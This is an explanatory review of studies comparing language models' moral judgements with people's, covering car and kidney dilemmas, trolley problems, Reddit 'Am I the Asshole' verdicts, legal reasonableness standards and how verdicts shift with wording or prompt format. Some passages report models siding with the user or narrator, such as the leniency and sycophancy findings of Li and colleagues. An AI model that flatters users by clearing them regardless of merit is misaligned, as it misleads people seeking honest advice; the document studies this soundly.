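People spared women in about 55 choices out of 100, and GPT-4 did so in about 70. People spared humans over pets in 80 choices out of 100, and GPT-4 did so in more than 95. Models often show stronger preferences than people, but not always. GPT-4o's preference for the young was weaker than people's (0.2 against 0.5), and both models slightly favoured the unfit. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models learned protective principles such as "women and children first" from their training data and apply them too rigidly.

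Averaging may explain at least some of the models' apparent extremity. The human figure of 0.1 for pedestrians is an average over a group that includes people who would nearly always save the pedestrians and people who would nearly always save the passengers. Any single respondent with a settled view will look extreme beside that average, and a model is more like one respondent than a group. The comparison also depends on which group is averaged. Japan had the weakest preference of 130 countries for saving the larger group, with an AMCE of 0.374 according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, so a model that exceeds the world average on this preference exceeds the Japanese average by more.

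*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), which also repeats the Moral Machine with language models, treats the models' decisiveness as overconfidence and contrasts it with the inner conflict people feel over such choices. That interpretation depends on individual people being unsure, not just disagreeing with one another. An experiment that lets respondents decline to choose can show whether they are unsure, which a forced choice between two cases can't.

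### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026. Two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who goes without will probably die within a year. The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took the human answers from earlier studies, whose participants had no specified medical training, according to a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026).

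In 14 of the pairs, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Models and people mostly agreed in favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. About 17% of people's choices went against the majority for that pair. When the researchers repeated the questions 60 times, the models departed from their own usual choice less often, in between 0.2% (Llama) and 6.2% (Claude) of answers.

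Another experiment tested how people and models weigh one attribute against another by having them compare eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was aged 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. People and models all agreed on the top two and bottom two patients. In ranking the middle four, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro ranked all eight as people did.

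Some models chose by a single attribute instead of weighing it against the others. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. This is a *lexicographic* ordering, in which a second attribute counts only if the patients tie on the first. People, by contrast, sometimes chose the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

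Models and people also differed on a further set of pairs, which earlier researchers had built to divide opinion. Most models did not let child dependents or light drinking make up for a record of serious crimes, though people did. Models also gave more weight than people to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

The researchers then repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it across all kinds of pairs. The models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, stayed well below the human rate. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The human answers therefore show hesitation that the models' answers lack, though it may not all be moral uncertainty. Hosseini told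 Fetzer that people may flip a coin because they don't want to accept agency, in which case some of them know which patient they would pick but don't want to be responsible for the choice.

### Training on human choices

Further training reduced the gap. Dickerson and colleagues took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. Qwen3-14B improved most. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was an option. The models also began to flip coins, which none of them had done before. But more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

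This result is less poor than it sounds, because the prompt described the two patients but not the person choosing, so the model had no information about which of the 132 people it was predicting. A decision tree, a simple program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% and 64% on the same data. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable scores are probably not far above these.

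The researchers also showed models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. With these examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82%, so the examples contained enough information about the person's priorities, but the language models made little use of it.

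### Levers, footbridges and surgeons

Unlike car and kidney dilemmas, which vary who the victims are, trolley problems vary what someone has to do to them. In the *bystander* case, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man onto the track. In the *surgeon* case, a doctor can save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. A *utilitarian* judges each act by its outcome, here the number of lives saved, while a *deontologist* holds that some ways of treating a person are wrong whatever the outcome. Most people think it is acceptable to pull the lever but not to push the man.

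In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 such cases to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. They also tested three sets of instructions to see whether a court could use such a model and still follow the law's own principles. The deontological instructions described human dignity as absolute and the number of lives saved as irrelevant. Under the utilitarian instructions, the model was to save as many lives as possible, and under the third set it was to balance the two. The table gives the share of answers in which the model sacrificed someone to save others. The shares for GPT-3.5 are calculated from the published totals.

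| | No instruction | Deontological | Balancing | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The human average was 0.52. GPT-3.5 appears to match it only because it refused to decide in 24% of its answers and the researchers counted refusals as not intervening. When it did choose, it chose the sacrifice about 70% of the time. Its low scores under the deontological and balancing instructions are also mostly due to refusals. GPT-4's answers barely changed under the deontological instruction. o3-mini followed that instruction closely, but its answers under the balancing instruction were almost the same as with no instruction.

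The results for individual cases are odder than the averages. Without instructions, GPT-4 always pulled the lever and rarely pushed the man, as most people would. But it nearly always sacrificed the surgeon's healthy patient, and the deontological instruction did not prevent this. The wording may partly explain the result. Engel and colleagues added a closing line to the cases that were not about trolleys to make them comparable, and their example is "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." A line like that mentions the patients saved but not the one killed, and it describes the killing as pulling a lever.

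The human reference data also come partly from psychological experiments and partly from neal.fun, a website where visitors play through "absurd trolley problems", so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. The statistical test treats about 20,000 repeated answers as independent, although the comparison rests on only 41 cases.

The version published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2026 adds four models from other companies. Its abstract, which the economist Alvin Roth (2026) reproduces in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched people most closely and that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little to the instructions.

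A utilitarian leaning is therefore common among these models but not universal. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies, and both models switched between utilitarian and deontological answers from one scenario to the next. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test with workplace requests, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a deontological principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist (guided by outcomes) of the leading models. The test measures what a model will do for a user, which is not quite the same as what it judges to be right, but Claude's result is consistent with its place in the trolley replication.

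### How firm the choices are

A model that picks the same patient 60 times out of 60 may have firm values. The simplest alternative explanation is a low temperature, which the kidney study largely rules out. The models gave their near-unanimous answers at temperature 1, and at temperature 2 GPT-4o still chose the same patient in all ten runs for 12 of the 14 pairs. (In two pairs its choice differed from the one at temperature 1, but it differed in the same way at temperature 0. Temperature alone cannot change which answer is most likely, so something else in the set-up had probably changed.) When they had the option of flipping a coin, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took it almost every time at temperature 2, but much of their output at that temperature was gibberish.

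The forced choice is not the whole explanation either, because the models kept choosing when they no longer had to. But it does make preferences look stronger than they are. A consistent respondent who thinks one patient's claim is only slightly better will choose that patient every time, just like one who thinks it is overwhelmingly better.

Changing a morally irrelevant detail is a better test of how firm a preference is. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku prioritised drinking over age when earlier questions and answers remained in the conversation, but rigidly prioritised age over drinking when each question was asked in a separate conversation. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude's preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences in the 14 pairs stayed the same under all of these changes, so models differ, but near-certainty in one format is poor evidence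 of a settled priority.

The form of the question also matters. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measures utilitarian leanings in 15 models by asking for ratings rather than choices. *Do no harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Llama models with this benchmark and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for people. On statements about harming someone for the greater good, people's answers centre on 4 out of 7, while the Llama models answered 2 or 3. Llama is less utilitarian than people by this measure, but much more utilitarian by Engel and colleagues' measure. The Llama versions differ, which may explain some of the contrast. But it is also easier, for people and models alike, to agree that using people as means is wrong than to let five people die for that principle.

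These dilemmas are limited evidence about ordinary judgement because their outcomes are certain, the respondent can't look for a third option, and the people involved are described only by a short list of attributes. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto acknowledge that their scenarios leave out road users' intentions and don't cover everyday, low-risk traffic decisions. An AMCE shows how a model weighs age against numbers when it has no other information. With an ordinary moral question, such as whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding, the person asking usually supplies a history, a motive and an excuse.

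## Everyday conflicts and the spread of human verdicts

People who post on r/AmItheAsshole often describe their conflicts at length, and readers still disagree about who was in the wrong. The human reference for such a conflict is therefore a split of verdicts, and a model can match the majority verdict while badly misestimating the split.

Suppose that 60 of 100 readers find a narrator's behaviour acceptable and 40 do not. Researchers then put the same story to two models, 100 times each:

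| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Same majority as people? | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | – | – |
| Model A | 98 | 2 | Yes | 0.38 |
| Model B | 45 | 55 | No | 0.15 |

The gap is the difference between the two shares of "acceptable" answers:

Δ = |p<sub>human</sub> − p<sub>model</sub>|.

For model A, the difference is |0.60 − 0.98| = 0.38. A study that counts majority verdicts would rank model A first, because it is the better guide to what most readers think. Model B would rank first in a study that measures spread, since it better reflects how divided readers are, although it puts the majority on the wrong side.

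### 1,618 dilemmas and their commenters

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to real conflicts from the forum. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies, each giving a verdict and the commenter's reasons. They kept only the YTA and NTA verdicts, which made up 98.6% of the total, and treated YTA as "unacceptable" and NTA as "acceptable".

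The forum's posts may be in the models' training data, and models also tend to favour the person telling the story. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms, then asked it three times whether the result looked like a post from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never classified as forum posts. In one of these, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report on her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule the girl didn't know about.

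The retelling brought the models' answers much closer to people's when over 90% of commenters opposed the narrator. Divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from above 0.35 with the original posts to 0.14 with the retold versions. When over 90% supported the narrator, it was 0.12 with both.

This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each. The researchers asked ten models about each dilemma once for every human verdict it had received, at temperature 1. In further tests, they gave the models the likely age and gender of commenters, and pooled all the models' answers into a "council".

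| | Average gap (Δ) |
|---|---|
| Three OpenAI models | 0.23–0.25 |
| Three Claude models | 0.29–0.33 |
| DBRX, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Models given commenters' characteristics | 0.27–0.29 |
| Council of models | 0.22 |

The gap between models and commenters was small when more than 90% of commenters gave the same verdict. It grew to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council when commenters split almost evenly. Even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time. The 2025 version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

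Comparison with two simple programs shows how large these gaps are. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five equal groups by level of consensus, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. A program that flipped a coin for every answer would have a gap of about 0.05 in the most divided group and 0.45 in the most united one, or 0.25 on average. A program that always gave the majority verdict would have the same average, but its gap would be about 0.45 in the most divided group and 0.05 in the most united one. On average, the OpenAI models were about as far from the spread of human verdicts as the coin-flipping program, although they went wrong on different dilemmas.

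A coin flip would also produce a small gap on divided cases, so a small gap proves little by itself. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports that several small models looked about as undecided as people because their answers were partly random, not because they had identified the hard cases. To match people, a model also has to answer consistently on the cases where people agree.

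### Fewer values in the explanations

Russo and colleagues used the commenters' reasons to compare the values behind the verdicts. A language model trained to recognise values found 3,783 different expressions of values in the human and model explanations, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers grouped these into 60 values with the help of software and five human reviewers.

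Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also in people's top ten. The models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned inclusivity, convenience and communication, among other values, more often than models did.

Some of this difference was to be expected, because dozens of strangers wrote the human explanations for each dilemma, while each model wrote its own repeatedly. But the difference was greatest on the dilemmas that divided people most, where people drew on a wider range of values and the models used the same few.

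The researchers' remedy, *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, gives the model a different set of values each time it answers. They first calculated how often each of the 60 values appeared in people's explanations overall, a distribution called G<sub>0</sub>. For each topic t they then estimated a separate distribution,

G<sub>t</sub> ~ Dirichlet(αG<sub>0</sub>),

where a Dirichlet is a random way of generating sets of proportions, and α controls how closely each topic's proportions follow the overall ones. For every answer it needs, the program draws a few values from the topic's distribution, gives each a weight, and tells the model to judge by them. If a dilemma has 32 human verdicts, the model answers it under 32 such profiles. The profiles contain no verdicts, so the model could in principle reach the same conclusion every time and just justify it differently.

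The average gap fell from the council's 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The share of the models' ten most-used values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The gap also fell from 24 points to 11 on 300 further dilemmas not used to build the list of values.

Flipping a coin would also give a gap of about 5 points on the most divided dilemmas, but it could not average 8 across all of them, so the profiles must have made the model's answers vary on roughly the right dilemmas. The 5-point figure is surprisingly low, because two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided crowd would typically differ by about 10 points. Someone should repeat this result before others rely on it.

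### Seven models, five verdicts

Russo and colleagues allowed only two verdicts, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) kept all five of the forum's labels in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*. They gave seven models 10,826 posts in their original wording. They chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 to avoid overlap with the models' training data, based on what the companies had disclosed. Their prompt used the forum's definitions of the labels, as did *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how verdicts change when the post or the question is changed.

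In one post, an 18-year-old woman with social anxiety asks her sibling to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive, which the staff keep locked up. The sibling refuses, thinking she needs to learn to talk to people. The top comment blamed the sibling for choosing that moment to teach a lesson. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed the sibling, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 blamed the sister, Gemma blamed both, and GPT-4 and Mistral blamed neither. Most of the models' answers discussed the anxiety at length but drew no conclusion from the fact that the purchase was a contraceptive, which was the whole basis of the human verdict.

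Over all the posts, the models differed from the forum and from each other:

| | Clears the narrator (NTA) | Blames the narrator (YTA) | Agreement with the forum | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's top comment | 76% | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
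| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

The last two columns give Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the amount expected by chance, and negative for less than that. When one label dominates, alpha can be low even if the raw agreement is high. A program that answered NTA to every post would match the forum 76% of the time, but its alpha would be about −0.1.

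Llama 2 blamed almost every narrator, while PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku cleared more of them than the forum did. Mistral mostly blamed both sides or neither. Its explanations often depended on whether anyone deserved to be called an "asshole", which on the forum means the person at fault. Mistral's low score comes partly from misunderstanding the labels, so it is weaker evidence of the model's moral views.

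All seven models are now old, but newer ones also differ widely, and results also vary widely with the protocol. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, gave four models versions of 11,270 forum posts that varied the genders of the two parties. The models cleared the narrator in 75% to 96% of cases. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, asked seven models to comment freely on the narrator's actions in 200 posts. The models found fault in 58% to 94% of them. Llama 3.1 70B blamed the narrator 8% of the time in Sharma's study, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B did so 87.5% of the time in Li's.

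The posts were different, and a free comment may contain a mild criticism that a choice between two labels would hide. But when Li and colleagues kept the posts the same and sent each one as if the user had written it, without asking for an evaluation, between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama) of the critical verdicts disappeared. A model's tendency to blame or clear narrators therefore depends partly on how researchers ask.

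### Pooling the models

Although the seven models rarely agreed, their combined votes followed the forum's opinion fairly well. When more models chose NTA for a post, a larger share of commenters had chosen it too, and that share rose most steeply between three and five votes. The same was true of YTA. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that a group of models can approximate the human consensus even when the individual models do not. Their evidence is an average over many posts, so it shows that the models' votes generally reflect how much people agree, but it doesn't show that the group matches the human verdict on any particular post.

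Russo and colleagues compared pooled and single models. Their council had the smallest gap of all the untreated methods, at 0.22, just below the 0.23 for OpenAI's o1. Pooling can also reproduce a division of opinion that no single model reflects. If six models always clear a narrator and four always blame him, the pool splits 60 to 40.

This only works if the models disagree, and newer ones may not disagree enough. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 requests for advice, such as whether a frightened manager should admit that fear to a team facing layoffs. For each request, ten people chose between two courses of action, and 25 models recommended one. Where people split about evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten models of different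 families agreed more than 83% of the time. The prompt told the models to commit to one option, which explains why they didn't hedge but not why they mostly chose the same one. A user who asks another company's model for a second opinion will therefore usually get the same recommendation.

Even where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. For example, nine of the ten people thought the manager should hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

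### What counts as reasonable

Courts often need to know what an ordinary person would find reasonable, such as how quickly a shop should clean up a spill. These judgements about what people should do have no fixed answer, so a range of opinion is normal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a Duke University study by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), compared 500 people with 26 models on 25 such questions. About half of the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what amount would be ideal. The models said what amount would be reasonable, answering each question 20 times.

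The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but usually varied less than people's answers. The variation differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions. Almost every model answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The researchers describe this as treating a *standard*, which calls for judgement in each case, as a *rule*, which states an exact limit.

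The typical answers differed too, often in favour of governments and companies:

| Median reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

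Patel and colleagues write that no average answer from the models was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 90 days and 10. They also think it unlikely that the answers came from the models' training data, but some may have. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. If the models were reproducing such figures, their answers reflect the law more than a bias towards the government, but they are still a poor substitute for a lay jury's judgement.

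The detention question is also an exception to the models' uniformity, because their answers varied more than people's did. Half of the models' answers were within 60 days of their median, compared with 8 days for people. The two medians were also very different.

### Whose judgements

A model that closely matches the Reddit forum's verdicts may not match those of people in general, because the forum's members are a particular group. Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that Reddit's users are mostly young, more often male, well educated and liberal or libertarian, and assume that the forum's members are similar. Russo and colleagues add that these members write in English, probably hold mainly Anglo-American norms, and are comfortable discussing private matters in public. The people who post are also not typical, since those who feel wronged are more likely to ask for a verdict than those who have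 plainly behaved badly. This helps to explain why members clear three in four narrators.

Paid samples have different biases. In the Duke study, which recruited through Prolific, nearly three quarters of participants were white and more than half had a university degree. Most of the human samples used in the rating studies described earlier were American. A model that matched all of these groups perfectly might still judge very differently from most people in the world.

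Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, over-45s and graduates than to other participants'. The differences were consistent but very small. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the models' answers scored 0.702 with men's and 0.695 with women's. The largest difference was between graduates (0.706) and others (0.687). The human groups differed reliably from each other on only three of the 25 questions. This is weak evidence that the models' answers represent one group, though the sample of 500 Prolific users included too few people from some groups to reveal much about them.

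Researchers also decide how much disagreement to keep in their data. In their table, Sachdeva and van Nuenen count only the top comment. Sharma and colleagues excluded posts on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of gender, but it removes the hardest cases. Even a full count of comments would miss the kind of indecision people showed in decisions about kidneys.

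### Advice and the spread of opinion

A simulated survey should reproduce the spread of human verdicts, since a researcher who sees 98% agreement will draw the wrong conclusions about a public that splits 60 to 40. Advice is different because each user gets only one reply. If a model drew its replies at random from the human distribution, it would tell six in ten users with the same story that they had behaved acceptably and the other four that they had not.

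Giving everyone the same answer also has a drawback. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that a model may advise millions of people, and that if it always takes one side of a question that divides the public, it pushes all of them toward that side. They use the spread of human verdicts to find where this happens, not as a target for models to match, and they leave open what a model should do instead.

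Most people may also be wrong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that matching human judgements may be an inadequate test for systems that give moral advice. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) distinguishes between two kinds of legal question. The first depends on what ordinary people would understand, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, so an accurate simulation of lay opinion comes close to answering it. The second sets a norm for what is reasonable, and lay opinion can inform that decision but cannot settle it. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding is usually asking a question of the second kind, though it may help them to know that others would disagree about it.

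A model could present several moral views in a single reply. Russo and colleagues tested a version of their method that combines several value profiles into one explanation, and asked 100 people to compare the results with ordinary explanations. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the combined explanations higher for reflecting several reasonable views (4.46 against 4.11) and about the same for clarity and usefulness. But they preferred the combined explanations in only 51.6% of 500 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

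## Asking again and asking differently

A user who asks for advice gets one reply to one telling of the story. If the user had asked again, or told the story in other words, the verdict might have been different. Researchers test this by keeping the events fixed and changing how they describe them or how they ask about them. (Rewordings that change the events, such as "shave" for "shame", are another matter, because there the verdict ought to change.)

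### How often a model disagrees with itself

Suppose a model clears a narrator in 90% of its replies and blames him in the other 10%. If someone sends it the same text twice, the two verdicts will differ 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). A researcher who changes a few words between the two requests and sees 18% of such verdicts flip therefore has no evidence that the wording matters. A flip rate is evidence of an effect only if it is higher than the rate for identical text.

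*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva (March 2026), measures both rates. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Four other models judged the originals and the altered versions at a temperature of 0.4.

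To find out how settled the verdicts were, the researchers put 200 of the original posts to each model 15 times and calculated the *normalised entropy* of the answers,

NE = −(1/log K) Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>,

where K is the number of possible labels (five) and p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers with label k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five labels. If 12 of the 15 answers are NTA and three are NAH, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the sum comes to 0.50, and dividing by log 5 (1.61) gives 0.31. An even split between two labels gives 0.43.

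They also judged every original post three times and counted how often the three verdicts were not unanimous. The last three columns show how often an altered version changed the verdict:

| | Mean entropy | Three runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
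| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant one about the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, which the paper treats as noise because it lies within the 4% to 13% range of self-disagreement. That comparison unduly favours the models, because a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority of the first three, whereas self-disagreement is any disagreement among three verdicts, which is more likely. For a model that wavers between two labels, chance alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the self-disagreement rate. That is about 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1, well below the observed 7.3%, and 4% to 9% for DeepSeek, a range that includes its observed 8.2%. So irrelevant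 details probably change a few of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

Altered versions were most likely to flip a verdict when the model's verdicts on the original had already varied between runs. To avoid building this link into the data, the researchers calculated the entropy of the verdicts from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the paper's abstract gives higher figures (0.37 to 0.71). The estimated chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. Verdicts that nobody was to blame flipped several times as often as verdicts that blamed the other party.

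### Viewpoint, persuasion and emotion

The two viewpoint versions changed 24.3% of verdicts. One version retold the post in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The other kept the first person but removed every trace of the forum and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" Blame tended to shift from one party to both or neither. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative.

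Most of the effect may instead come from leaving the forum's format, an explanation that fits their data at least as well. The retold posts came with different instructions and labels, in which phrases such as "in the wrong" replaced the forum's abbreviations. The first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, even though it barely changed the viewpoint of posts already written in the first person. The third-person version flipped 27.3%, so the change of person may account for only about six percentage points. Not every flip is a change for the worse, since the neutral retellings in Russo and colleagues' study brought models closer to the commenters when most commenters opposed the narrator.

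Six further versions each added a sentence meant to push the verdict one way. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Protesting one's innocence was meant to lower that share but raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but switched to blaming him when the closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Even the sentences meant to clear the narrator led to more flips towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938), the opposite of what one would expect if the models simply sided with the user.

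It's hard to say how many of these flips are mistakes. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is giving evidence that might change a careful reader's mind too.

Adding an emotion to a scenario can also change a model's judgement. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to each of 4,678 contested situations from the forum, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale. Ratings from Alibaba's small Qwen-3-8B changed most. Positive emotions raised them by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings moved by only +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell slightly in both cases.

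The researchers also used sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, someone may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is her birthday, but not because she cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama 3.1 8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the sets, compared with 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of that 3% or 4% may be noise, because the main results don't include a comparison with rating the same claims twice.

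Saim and Jiang report that people do not show these shifts, but they asked only four people, who rated 100 situations each. Their average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and to 4.07 with negative ones. The first increase is larger than GPT-5.1's. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. The small models' shifts of more than a point are probably larger than most people's, but the larger models may be no more sensitive than people are. Remorse also raised the models' ratings, and it is reasonable to think better of someone who regrets what they did.

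### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next left the text alone and changed the elicitation protocol. In their standard version the model gives its verdict and then explains it. One alternative reversed that order. Another moved the same instructions to the *system message*, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions. The third sent the post with no instructions or labels at all, and a second model sorted the replies into the five categories. On 100 unaltered posts, the share of verdicts that differed from the standard version was:

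| | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the identical question again, but moving its instructions changed two in five of its verdicts. A model's consistency on a repeated prompt therefore does not predict how it will respond to a different one.

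Over a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, the protocols with labels agreed with each other 67.6% of the time. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three protocols, a figure that apparently includes the replies without instructions. On the original posts, about 65% of verdicts stayed the same across the three protocols that used labels.

The paper concludes that protocol matters more than anything in the story, but the two sets of flip rates come from different mixtures of posts. By design, each of the four verdicts made up a quarter of the protocol sample. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. A sample with a larger share of unstable verdicts would show more flips whatever the researchers changed.

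Sorting errors also inflate the last column. The sorting model chose the same category, out of five, as one human rater for only 48% of replies and as the other for 56%, though the raters agreed with each other on only 68%. The model and the raters agreed much more on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Among replies given without instructions, 775 cleared a narrator who was blamed under the standard protocol, and 100 blamed one who was cleared under it. Li and colleagues found the same leniency when they sent posts as though the user had written them.

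### Does reasoning help?

Four models that write out their reasoning before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the 1,200 posts. The researchers examined about 9,800 of the reasoning texts, and 46% contained some checking, such as reconsidering a first impression. On posts where a model checked itself under every protocol, its verdicts agreed across protocols 38% of the time, compared with 76% on posts where it never did. Different models tended to check themselves on the same posts, so the most likely explanation is that hard cases cause both the checking and the changed verdicts.

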